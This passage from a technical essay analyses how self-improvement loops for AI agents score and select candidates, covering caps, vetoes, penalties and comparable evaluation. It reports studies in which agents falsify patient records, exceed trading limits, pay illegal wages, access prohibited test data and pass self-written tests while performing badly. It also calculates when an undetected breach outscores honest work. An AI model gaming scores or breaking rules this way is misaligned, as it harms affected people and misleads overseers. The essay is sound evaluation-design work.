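*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) argues for this approach in describing Praxa, a software framework that controls what an AI agent may do and which version of it may go into service. Creadore points out that a candidate version could raise average quality while introducing one authorisation failure, and that a weighted score might let gains in accuracy or latency offset that failure. Praxa therefore accepts a candidate only if it does not regress on any protected dimension, such as authorisation or safety, is no less effective than the incumbent, stays within limits on cost and time, and strictly improves at least one measure on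 held-out or adversarial cases. People may still compute a summary score for their reports, but it does not affect which version goes into service.

The argument is sound, but Praxa's results barely test it. In the main comparison, the incumbent and the candidate each completed all 180 trials with perfect accuracy and no protected violations, and the candidate won by using 37% fewer tokens. That comparison didn't include the case the rule is meant to catch, a candidate with a better average and a hidden violation. In an earlier development run, the rule did keep the incumbent because of a protected violation.

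When the measures are noisy, protected dimensions can rule out candidates that are no worse than the incumbent. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent on five protected measures with independent errors, it will look worse on at least one of them about 97% of the time. Praxa mostly avoids this because its protected dimensions are counts of violations that must be zero. For a graded measure such as correctness, the shop would have to allow a margin. A one-point margin lets correctness fall by a point with every accepted candidate, unless the shop also compares each candidate with a fixed earlier version.

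The loop still has to choose between candidates that pass every check, and it can use an average to do so. The average lets a gain on one dimension offset a loss on another, but only among dimensions that the shop is willing to trade off.

### How a cap can make a breach pay

Suppose a customer forgets to include the order number. Without it the agent guesses and reaches the wrong decision, so it scores 0 for correctness, 60 for clarity and 85 for speed, for a combined score of 35. It could instead search payment records that company policy bars it from opening. It would then decide correctly but more slowly, scoring 100, 60 and 60, for a combined score of 80. The cap reduces the 80 to 50, which is still more than 35, so the agent scores higher by breaking the policy even if the shop catches it every time.

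When honest work earns more than the cap, the result depends on how often the shop catches breaches. The economist Gary Becker made this point about crime in 1968, arguing that people weigh the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of the punishment. If honest work earns h, a breach earns b, the cap is c and the shop detects a share p of breaches, then a breach earns (1 − p)b + pc on average. It pays whenever

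p < (b − h) / (b − c)

Suppose honest work scores 70, an undetected breach scores 90, and a detected breach loses 40 points. Breaches then score higher on average than honest work whenever the shop detects fewer than half (20/40) of them. Selection alone is enough to favour prompts that lead to these higher-scoring breaches.

A lower cap reduces the detection rate that the shop needs. This table gives the rate below which a breach pays:

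| | Cap of 50 | Cap of 25 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work earns 35, a breach 80 | Always pays | 82% | 56% |
| Honest work earns 70, a breach 90 | 50% | 31% | 22% |

Giving every breach a zero has a problem that the economist George Stigler identified in uniformly severe punishment in 1970. If a minor offence carries the same penalty as a major one, someone who has committed the minor offence has no reason to stop there. Economists call the incentive to stop "marginal deterrence".

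A cap provides no marginal deterrence within a case. Once the agent has opened the barred payment records, its reply can score at most 50, and also promising a forbidden refund doesn't lower that limit. If the reply would otherwise have earned only 40, a second breach that improves it can raise the score to 50. A score of zero has the same flaw, because further breaches can't lower it. No single number can therefore provide both the harsh penalties that rare detection calls for and the graded penalties that deter further breaches.

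The cap also penalises good replies more than poor ones. For the same breach, a reply that would have scored 95 loses 45 points, while one that would have scored 45 loses none. This can hide progress between candidates. If one candidate's replies score 55 before the cap and another's score 95, and all of them breach policy, both candidates end up with 50. A person might easily remove the breach from the better candidate and get an excellent agent, but only if the log keeps the uncapped scores and the number of breaches.

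Instead of capping each case, a shop could cap the whole score, so that a breach in any case limits the candidate's average to 50. One breach in a hundred cases would lower a candidate's average from 92 to 50, a drop of 42 points and a hundred times the drop under a per-case cap. The cap works as a veto if the incumbent averages 76, because no candidate with a known breach can replace it, but a candidate with breaches can still beat an incumbent that averages 45.

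Capping the whole score deters further breaches less than capping each case does, because after a breach in one case, breaches in the other 99 carry no extra penalty. It also makes a bad incumbent hard to repair. If the incumbent has forty breaches and a candidate has one, both score 50, so the candidate doesn't count as an improvement. Caps per case would raise the candidate's score for each breach it removed, as long as honest work in those cases scores more than 50.

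### Do agents break rules to reach a target?

These calculations matter partly because agents sometimes break rules to raise their scores. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 40 scenarios in which an agent works in a simulated computer system towards a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent must invite 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database are eligible. The other 25 have a laboratory value just above the limit. One model called these values "data entry errors" and overwrote all 25 records.

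Each scenario has two versions. The "mandated" version tells the agent to ensure the result, and the "incentivized" version only states the target and what depends on it. A panel of four language models rated each run from 0 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation.

In the benchmark's current version, the 12 models' violation rates range from 0% to 62.8%, and nine are at 25% or above. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while the rate was 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Stating the target was often enough to produce violations. Grok broke rules in 56.4% of the incentivized runs, compared with 69.2% of the mandated ones, and GPT-5.5 broke them more often when incentivized (25.0% against 17.5%). Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors, as the rate fell in five of the nine families compared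 and rose in four, including from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

Few of these violations came from ignorance of the rules. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the eleven models with violations recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical. They conclude that training should teach agents to treat rules as limits on which strategies are available, rather than as penalties to weigh against the reward. This is the same distinction as the one between a protected dimension and a cap.

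The rates do not predict how often deployed agents break rules. Li and colleagues built loopholes into some of the scenarios, and no person verified the panel's ratings. The rates also varied greatly with small changes in setting. The models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal with nearly the same task.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the target causes the violations. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models manage a portfolio for 30 periods under a limit on how much they could hold of one asset. The return target rose every ten periods in one arm and stayed fixed in the other. No model broke the limit under the fixed target or in the first ten periods under the rising one. The rising target then exceeded what any permitted trade could achieve,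 and the average violation rate was 87.5% in the next ten periods and 84.0% in the last ten.

Results were more mixed in a task about wages, where the final cost target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Three models kept to the minimum throughout, and the other five paid the illegal wage in 47% to 100% of their final-phase decisions.

In separate one-off tests, all eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the portfolio limit. When they had only a return target and no request to exceed the limit, two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of their trades. A shop that tests its refund agent by asking it to break policy would miss this kind of failure.

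The target also rises in an improvement loop, because each accepted candidate sets the score that the next one has to beat. When honest improvements run out, the proposer is in much the same position as the portfolio agents. The comparison is imperfect, because Ling and colleagues' agents acted on the target directly, whereas here only the proposer sees the score and the refund agent does not. But it is consistent with Codex turning to special cases late in the Quran-verse experiment. The jump in violations within a single phase also suggests that anyone watching for a gradual rise may not have time to step in.

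Agents also face pressure from sources other than targets. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents break more of their constraints. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes tests in which a rule, such as a ban on air travel, forbids the only feasible way to do an urgent task. The right response is to explain that the task can't be done within the rules, but the researchers expected agents to mistake this for failure.

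A score can have the same flaw. In the case of the missing order number, the honest agent earned 35 because it guessed. If the label gave full marks for asking the customer for the number, honest work might earn 90, and a breach worth 80 would earn less even if it were never detected. Raising the reward for honest work is often easier than catching more breaches. But the labels have to mark asking as wrong wherever the agent could have solved the case without it, or the loop will produce an agent that asks for more information every time.

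### Vetoes and false alarms

A veto rejects a candidate for a violation, so no gain elsewhere can offset a detected breach. Several recent training methods apply this idea to single answers. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against gaming, to make gaming "categorically unprofitable". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same when an answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Both methods score the case zero, so the last column of the table above applies, and a breach can still bring a net gain if detection is poor.

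*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a one-sided veto. If a detector finds a known exploit in an image, the method cancels any positive reward. An image without exploits gets no bonus, so a model can't collect points for harmlessness while doing nothing useful, as it could if compliance were another term in the sum. But the rule leaves negative rewards unchanged, so it only caps the reward for a detected exploit at zero. If an image without exploits would have scored −1 and an exploit raises the score to zero after the veto, the model still gains from the exploit even when the detector always catches it, as it did from the breach in the missing-order case.

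Rejecting the whole candidate for a single breach closes that gap, but false alarms can then cause many clean candidates to be rejected. Suppose the check wrongly reports a breach in 1% of clean cases. Over 100 cases, a clean candidate's chance of passing is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the veto rejects about 63% of clean candidates. With 500 cases it rejects more than 99%. To reject only 5% of clean candidates over 100 cases, the check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%. These figures assume independent errors. If a check reacts to a particular phrase, its false alarms will cluster in the candidates that use it, and the loop will learn to avoid the phrase.

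It is better to have a person check each alarm, and let only confirmed breaches trigger the veto, than to reject a candidate automatically after four or more alarms. The automatic rule would reject fewer than 2% of clean candidates, but a candidate could commit up to three real breaches without being rejected. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the person would read about one reply per clean candidate, or about a hundred a night for a loop that tries a hundred candidates. The shop can reduce that number by skipping any candidate that would not have won anyway.

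A veto also depends on detecting breaches. A check that catches half of all breaches will reject a candidate with ten of them 99.9% of the time, but a candidate with a single breach only half the time. A veto is therefore poor at stopping candidates that rarely commit breaches, and a loop that tries many candidates will eventually accept some of them.

### Penalties that grow with the violation rate

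Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, offers a graded penalty. GroundEval checks whether an agent reached its answer from evidence that it was allowed to use. It reads the record of the agent's searches and lookups and counts violations, such as opening a file that the person in question had no right to see or using a document written after the relevant date. The adjusted score is

S = (w₁ × answer score + w₂ × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

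The trajectory score rates how the agent gathered its evidence. The two weights add up to 1, and v is the violation rate over all the agent's tool calls.

| Violation rate v | Multiplier (1 − v)² |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 |

Unlike a cap, the multiplier still discourages further violations after the first. In a run of 100 tool calls, the first violation removes about 2% of the score and the fifty-first still removes about 1%. Better work also raises the score at any violation rate below 100%, so progress stays visible. One false alarm in 100 calls removes only about 2%, a far milder penalty than a veto.

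Because the penalty is mild, an agent can still score higher by breaking the rules. If the refund agent opens one barred record in four tool calls, its score falls from 80 to 45, which is still higher than the 35 it would get honestly. The agent can also add sixteen harmless searches to reduce its violation rate from one in four calls to one in twenty, which raises the multiplier from 0.56 to 0.90. A penalty based on the number of violations would prevent this dilution. The formula also treats every violation as equally serious, so a glance at the wrong file lowers the score as much as a leak of customer data.

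Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company. Violations occurred only in questions about what a particular employee could have known, at a rate of 12.4%. The multiplier lowered the average score on those questions from 0.468 to 0.359. However, in a worked example with seven violations, the reported adjusted score of 0.230 equals the trajectory score of 0.384 times its weight of 0.6, so Flynt seems not to have applied the multiplier there. Nobody has reported using this score to select candidates in a loop, so its resistance to gaming is unknown.

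### Re-scoring without the tainted part

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only what the cheating could have contributed. In this benchmark, a language model acts as a researcher and has 24 hours to improve an agent by training the model inside it, rewriting the software around that model, or both. The researcher may not use the test tasks or other protected material. If an audit confirms cheating, the benchmark discards the trained weights and scores the original base model with the researcher's final software.

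After each run, an auditing agent applies six fixed checks to the full record of tool calls, file access, training data and network logs, and the researchers review whatever it flags. They confirmed violations in 22 of 75 runs. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each accounted for seven of these runs, Qwen3.8-max for six, Claude Opus 5 for two and GPT-6 Astra for none. In all 22 runs, the model accessed prohibited data, and in six it also trained on that data.

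The rule preserves credit for honest work that a score of zero would erase, but it is a weak deterrent. It removes the gains from cheating without adding a further penalty, so a researcher caught cheating loses only its training gains, which are usually small. In the 53 submitted systems without violations, the rewritten software contributed 15.7 points of the average improvement and training only 4.9. Training sometimes lowers performance (every coding model that Astra trained did worse than the base model in development), so re-scoring could raise a cheater's result.

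Xiao and colleagues argue that resetting the weights removes the contamination, because their screening found no test content or task-specific code in the final software. This argument is convincing for copied answers, but less so for the 16 runs that accessed prohibited data without training on it. A researcher that has read protected material can use what it learned to make design choices that look general, and no such screening would detect them.

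They also report results under a stricter rule, which resets all 22 runs to the initial system:

| Researcher | Base model with final software | Initial system |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.93 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.40 | 7.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.24 | 8.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.19 | 21.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.23 | 31.23 |

The ranking is the same under both rules, so the choice matters little for comparing these five models. Other benchmarks use different rules. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives a zero to any trial in which intentional cheating reached the graded work. This changed the scores of 8 of the 2,912 trials but did not change any model's rank. PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents train models, gives a flagged run the score of the untrained base model.

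Mistakes matter more in an improvement loop than in a ranking, because each accepted candidate becomes the starting point for the next round. If a candidate refund agent has a new search tool and a clearer prompt, and the tool opens payment records the agent is barred from using, the shop can remove the tool, rerun the test cases and keep the prompt if it still beats the incumbent. This works only if the shop can identify and remove the part that caused the breach. If the cause is spread throughout the prompt, the shop has no version without the breach to re-score and has to reject the candidate.

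## Keeping scores comparable when the evaluation set changes

To decide whether to replace the incumbent, we compare its score with the candidate's, which makes sense only if both come from the same test. People add cases, drop others and revise the criteria between sessions, so the score can rise even when the agent has got worse.

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 40 cases and runs each case several times to get a pass rate. In an easy case, a customer might want to return a shirt bought last week. In a hard one, the customer and the courier might disagree about when the parcel arrived.

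| | Easy cases | Pass rate | Hard cases | Pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session one | 20 | 90% | 20 | 40% | 65.0 |
| Session two | 30 | 88% | 10 | 38% | 75.5 |

The score rose by 10.5 points even though the agent did two points worse on each kind of case. On session two's cases, the first agent would have scored 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5. The easier mix therefore added 12.5 points, and the agent's decline subtracted 2. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A loop that compares 75.5 with 65 will replace the better agent with the worse one.

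### How the test gets easier

The mix can change by chance. If the shop draws 40 cases at random from a large pool that is half easy and half hard, each extra easy case adds about 1.25 points. The mix alone will raise the score by 5 points or more from one session to the next about one time in five. A draw of 30 easy cases happens only about one time in a thousand, so a shift as large as the one in the table probably has another cause. Drawing a fixed number of cases from each group keeps the mix constant.

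People also retire cases they think are faulty. Suppose the agent always fails five of the hard cases in session one, and a reviewer decides their labels are wrong. Removing them raises the score from 65 to 74. Some of those labels may be wrong, but a reviewer who examines only failures will miss the wrong labels that give the agent undeserved passes.

One solution is to review a sample of passed cases by the same standard. Another is to look for faults without relying on this agent's results. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Land and Bikel that uses item response theory to find likely labelling errors. This method, which comes from educational testing, estimates test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A case looks suspicious if strong agents fail it more often than weak ones.

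Scores can also mislead when the agent chooses its own tasks. It may write easy tests that inflate its score, as the next section discusses, but the score can also understate its progress. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) describes two systems, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, in which a model invents its own training tasks and earns a reward for tasks near the limit of its ability. The tasks get harder as the model improves, so its success rate may hardly move.

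New criteria can raise the score of old replies. If an agent averages 8 out of 10 on seven criteria and someone adds four on which it scores 9, its average rises to about 8.4. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for emotional-support conversations and had a language model propose changes to it. The system kept a change only if it raised the product of four measures of the rubric's quality, including how well the rubric separates models and how stable its scores are. The rubric grew from 7 to 11 criteria in 11 rounds.

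The system never reworded an existing definition, and people could undo each change separately, so scores on the old dimensions stayed comparable. To check this, Huang and colleagues rescored the original responses of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with the new rubric. On restraint in giving advice, GPT-5 had scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1, and with the new rubric it scored 2.53 points below. This test is fairly easy to pass because the definition of that dimension had not changed. But the procedure is good because the responses are fixed, so any difference must come from the rubric or the judge.

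An average over eleven dimensions is not comparable to an average over seven, even if the old definitions stay the same. The average can also hide a decline when the rubric doesn't change. For example, between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average over the original nine dimensions fell by only 0.32.

Replacing the judge model can affect scores as much as rewriting the criteria. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about 15 times as much between judge models as between repeated runs of the same judge.

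### Shortcuts carried over in memory

Even if the cases and criteria stay the same, the test can get easier for an agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions. The notes may contain answers or record habits that scored well.

Shi and colleagues tested the second possibility with 41 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gives the agent a new request and records of three successful and three failed earlier interactions. The researchers wrote these records so that a shortcut seems to be rewarded. In the customer-service cases, unconditional refunds had received high ratings, while replies that followed company policy had received low ones. GPT-5 judged whether the agent resisted the shortcut, and people cross-checked its judgments.

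Six models took the test before and after self-improvement training, and resistance fell in five of them. Each case is worth 2.4 points, so two of the five declines amount to only two or three cases, but the others are large:

| Base model | Before training | After training | Trained with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
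| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |

The supervisor, ANCHOR, is a separate language model that reviews the agent's tasks, reasoning and results during training and adds general criticism to the agent's prompt. It helped five of the six models, though three stayed below their original level. Its instructions include watching for unnecessary freebies given to satisfy past preferences, which is very close to what the customer-service cases test. It might do less well against shortcuts that its instructions don't list.

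The experiment suggests that self-improvement training can make a model more willing to copy whatever scored well before, and a loop's score history contains many examples to copy. Because the researchers wrote the records, the experiment can't show how often a loop's own notes distort its score. It also doesn't test leaked answers.

The shop can check whether the agent's notes contain answers to old cases by running the agent with and without them, on old cases and on new ones of similar difficulty. If the notes help only on the old cases, they probably contain answers. This check won't catch a bad habit that the score rewards on every case, such as refunding too readily, so somebody also has to read the notes.

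### Why not keep the same test forever?

Keeping the same cases, criteria and judge would make scores comparable across sessions, but the loop would gradually overfit to them. *Teaching Agents to Improve Themselves* (2026), a developer's account of a loop for agents that audit smart contracts, gives an extreme example. The loop wrote prompts that contained hints about known vulnerabilities. These prompts scored 99.3% on the training benchmarks but 52.1% on the test benchmarks, and the loop rejected them because the gap exceeded 15 points.

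That loop uses three benchmarks for training and three for testing, and rotates them each cycle so that none stays in training forever. Rotation makes memorising less useful, but it also makes progress harder to measure. The developer reports a rise from 66% to 81%, but with so few benchmarks, an easier set could account for part of it.

Schools and licensing bodies have the same problem. As *Evaluating Equating Results in the Non-Equivalent Groups with Anchor Test Design* (Duong, 2011) explains, they use several versions of a test so that questions do not leak, but the versions often differ despite efforts to make them alike.

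Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, offers a theoretical case for refreshing the evaluator. In his model, an alignment coefficient, ρ, measures how well the changes favoured by the loop's internal score agree with real improvement. It starts near 1 and falls as the agent changes:

rate of change of ρ ≈ −γ × speed at which the agent changes

Here γ is a positive constant. The model guarantees improvement on average only while ρ stays above a threshold of roughly

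ρ_crit ≈ ηL(σ_G² + σ_V²) / (2‖g\*‖²)

In this formula, η is the step size, L measures how sharply the slope of true capability can change, and the two σ² terms are the noise in generating and in scoring outputs. The term g\* is the slope of true capability, or how much real improvement a small change could bring.

If ρ starts at 1 and loses 0.1 per session, and the threshold is 0.2, the guarantee lapses after eight sessions. Doubling the step size doubles both the loss per session and the threshold, so the guarantee lapses after three. The threshold also rises as real improvements run out, because g\* shrinks.

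Chojecki concludes that a loop needs new human data, stronger teachers or richer verifiers from time to time to bring ρ back towards 1. He presents the decay as a heuristic, and nobody has measured γ. In his model, ρ also falls as fast when the agent learns something useful as when it learns the test, which seems wrong. Crossing the threshold removes only the guarantee, so the agent might still improve. The model is a reasonable argument for refreshing the evaluator at some point, but the shop can't use it to decide when.

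### Evaluators that improve with the agent

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the evaluator without mixing old and new scores. The system searches through many versions of an agent and divides the search into epochs. Within each epoch, the same fixed evaluator grades every agent. Meanwhile, challenger evaluators compete with it on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as scientific papers that reviewers accepted or rejected.

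At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it beats it on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, and the current one stays if they tie. If the challenger wins, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator but keeps the others, such as the results of software tests. When the search returns to an old agent, the new evaluator grades that agent's saved outputs, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the work.

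Deleting the old scores when a new evaluator took over permanently changed the ranking of agents. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed after the switch, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. This shows that the old scores would have kept influencing the search, but not that the new ranking was better.

The agents' scores often drop when a stricter evaluator takes over and then climb again, but the drop does not mean that the agents got worse. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare scores across epochs only where a fixed anchor exists, as it does for programming and for the evaluators themselves. Writing papers and writing proofs have no such anchor, so they pick a winner in each epoch and have a fixed panel grade the winners afterwards. One panel reviewer accepted 2% of a writer's papers and another accepted 81% of the same writer's, so an acceptance rate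 means little unless the reader knows which reviewer it came from.

With a similar amount of search, the panel accepted 38.8% of papers from a writer trained with changing reviewers and 21.8% from a writer trained with a fixed reviewer. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the system solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and the baseline solved 75.0%. The programming result is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the evaluator, because the system also had a code reviewer that the baseline lacked.

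On proofs, the system's best prover earned a mean grade of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. This advantage disappeared when the system's own grader was removed from the panel, which changed the grades to 4.03 and 4.08.

### Three sessions and one hidden test

In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) graded agents on the same held-out set in every session and never showed them the scores. They turned published papers into research tasks and gave each of four models three sessions, of up to an hour each, on 120 tasks. Every session began with an empty context, but the second and third inherited the previous session's solution, saved versions, experiment log and notes. The agents could check their work on separate development cases.

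To compare different tasks, they put every result on a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (target result − starting result)

In a weather-estimation task, for example, the starting solution had an error of 1.786 and the target was 1.156, so a method with an error of 1.390 scores 0.63. The median scores were:

| Model | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
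| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.673 | 0.747 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.647 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.129 | 0.277 | 0.332 |

Because the test set, starting result and target stay the same for each task, none of these gains can come from an easier test. The researchers also graded every saved version afterwards and found that some agents had submitted a worse solution than one they had already saved. This would be hard to notice if the test kept changing.

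The inherited notes may not have caused the gains, because each session also gave the agents more time and the study did not separate the two effects. Hiding the scores did not fully protect the test, since agents accessed held-out material or another run's graded record in 22 of the 480 chains of sessions. Wang and colleagues kept these chains in their main results and reported that excluding them changed the medians by at most 0.006.

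An improvement loop can copy this design if people use the hidden set only to check progress. Once scores on that set determine what the loop keeps, the set gradually becomes less reliable as a check.

### Running both versions on the same cases

The simplest remedy is to run the incumbent again whenever the evaluation set changes. Both versions should run on the same cases, with the same criteria and judge. In the example at the start of this section, the incumbent would score 77.5 on session two's cases and the candidate 75.5, so the shop would keep the incumbent. The shop needs to run the incumbent only once for each new set, however many candidates it tests on that set.

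Before changing anything, the shop should also rerun the incumbent on the old set. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar good practice in their agents, reproducing an inherited solution's recorded score before any edit. If the incumbent's score has moved by more than the usual noise, something other than the agent's code has changed, perhaps the judge or the language model behind the agent.

Neither version should have notes about the test cases, or the comparison will favour the one that has seen more of them. If only the criteria or the judge changed, the shop can regrade the saved replies instead of rerunning the agents.

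### Anchor cases and equating

Sometimes the old agent can't run any more, for instance because a provider has withdrawn its model. Or the shop may want to follow progress over ten sessions without rerunning ten agents. It can then use anchor cases, which stay in every version of the evaluation set. If half the anchors are easy and half are hard, the agents in the example would average 65 and 63 on them, and with enough runs the decline would be visible.

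Educational testing has a more general method called equating, which adjusts scores on different versions of a test so that they can be used interchangeably. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several ways to collect the data. In the single-group design, the same people take both versions. In another, different groups take different versions plus a shared anchor test, which is used to measure how much the groups differ in ability. People may learn from the first test or tire before the second, but the single-group design suits agents well because an agent can be restored to its earlier state.

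*An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes three equating methods. Mean equating shifts all scores by the average difference between the two versions. Linear equating also adjusts for a difference in spread, and equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same percentile rank. The last two need scores from many test takers, so a loop with a few agents will usually have to use mean equating.

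In the example, the incumbent scores 65 on the old set and 77.5 on the new one, so the new set is 12.5 points easier for it. Subtracting 12.5 from the candidate's 75.5 gives 63 on the old scale, which is below the incumbent's 65. This correction holds only for agents similar in ability to the incumbent. An agent that passes 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones would gain only 3.75 points from the new mix, so subtracting 12.5 would make it look much worse than it is. The shop needs to repeat the calculation as its agent improves.

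A few anchor cases are not enough. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that equating errors tended to grow as the anchor test got shorter. Scores on so few cases are also noisy. If an agent with the pass rates in the example took ten easy and ten hard anchors twice, its two scores would differ by ten points or more about half the time. The shop would need about 3,300 runs of each agent, such as 330 anchors run ten times each, for a two-point decline to equal even two standard errors.

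Anchors can also leak or become too easy. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a check that the shop could adapt. It compares versions of a benchmark in different languages, using the items with the most stable difficulty to put both versions on one scale, and tests the remaining items for shifts in difficulty. In a loop, a case that suddenly became much easier than others of its kind might have leaked into the agent's notes.

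*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) links AI scores across 64 benchmarks and records when each one saturates, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to show further progress. HellaSwag, one of its anchors, saturated in 2023. The shop should therefore add harder anchors before the old ones saturate, and use both sets for at least one session.

Item response theory offers a more ambitious solution. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of passing a case depends only on the agent's ability minus the case's difficulty:

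chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On this scale, the agent in the example lost about 0.2 on easy cases and 0.1 on hard ones, so its estimated ability falls whatever the mix of easy and hard cases. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed anchor set to define such a scale and places newly generated cases on it when the old ones become too easy for a model. But estimating difficulty well takes results from many different models. Metabench, a project reviewed in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, used more than 5,000 model records. A self-improvement loop mostly produces near-copies of one agent, so sorting cases into difficulty groups is more practical for the shop.

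### Reporting and record-keeping

If the cases are grouped by difficulty, the shop can report each group's pass rate beside the overall score. Readers would then see that session two was not progress, because the pass rate fell from 90% to 88% in one group and from 40% to 38% in the other. The shop can also calculate the overall score with fixed weights, such as half for each group, however many cases each contains. The overall score is then 65 for session one and 63 for session two.

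People should assign cases to groups before the session, using something that doesn't depend on the current agent's results, such as the number of policy rules that apply to each case. If the "hard" group consists of cases the agent failed last time, the agent will seem to improve on them in the next run even if it hasn't changed, because some of those failures were bad luck.

Every score needs a label identifying the exact version of the cases, the criteria, the judge and its prompt, and the agent's notes. The loop can then reject comparisons between scores whose test versions differ. Iacob and colleagues similarly record which evaluators affected each score, so their system can delete the affected scores when an evaluator changes.

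The shop also needs a log of retired cases that records the date, the person responsible, the agent's pass rate on the case and the reason for removing it. A label that contradicts the returns policy is a valid reason, but repeated failure by the agent is not. When the shop retires cases, it should publish that session's score with and without them. If removing five cases raises the score from 65 to 74, readers can then see that the nine-point gain came from the removal and not from an improvement in the agent.

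## When the agent writes its own tests

In some improvement loops, the agent rewrites its tests in every round, along with the code or prompt that the tests check. This is convenient because an agent can make hundreds of edits a night, too many for people to write new tests after each one.

An agent's own tests can miss its mistakes even when it isn't cheating. Suppose the model that rewrites the refund agent's prompt misreads the returns policy and thinks customers have 60 days to return a parcel, when they have 30. It writes 60 days into the prompt, then writes a test that expects the agent to approve a refund requested on day 45. The candidate passes because the prompt and the test contain the same mistake.

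### High self-scores and poor play

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's scores on its own tests can diverge from its real performance. They had seven language models write programs that played five Atari games without using neural networks. Each run started with a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests returned a self-score from 0 to 1, typically the share of tests that passed.

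The researchers separately measured each program's real game score over 30 full episodes. The episodes included changes the agent could not observe, such as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's last move instead of making the new one. The agent never saw these scores, and they did not affect which programs the loop kept. Guo and colleagues use the term *verifier-deployment gap* for cases where the self-score stays high while the real score is low, falling or unable to recover.

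With no protection, the seven models finished like this:

| Game | Random play | Final real scores | Models below random | Final self-scores | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 0 to 19.1 | 1 | 0.77 to 1.00 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 6 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 14.6 |
| SpaceInvaders | 148 | 0 to 310 | 3 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 1,669 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 0 to 110 | 3 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 42,055 |
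| MsPacman | 307 | 180 to 1,572 | 2 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 6,952 |

The final self-score was at least 0.70 for all 35 pairs of model and game, yet 15 of the programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 had a self-score of 1.00 in every game, although its programs lost every point in Pong and scored nothing in Seaquest.

The count of 15 programs below random makes the programs look slightly worse than they were, because it includes six Pong programs that were only a third of a point below random. Random play in Pong loses by 20.7 points on average, and the worst possible result is a loss by 21. Without Pong, 9 of 28 programs did worse than random. A self-score is also a pass rate, and a program can pass sensible tests of its parts while still playing badly. The self-score did not fall when the real score did, which is more worrying.

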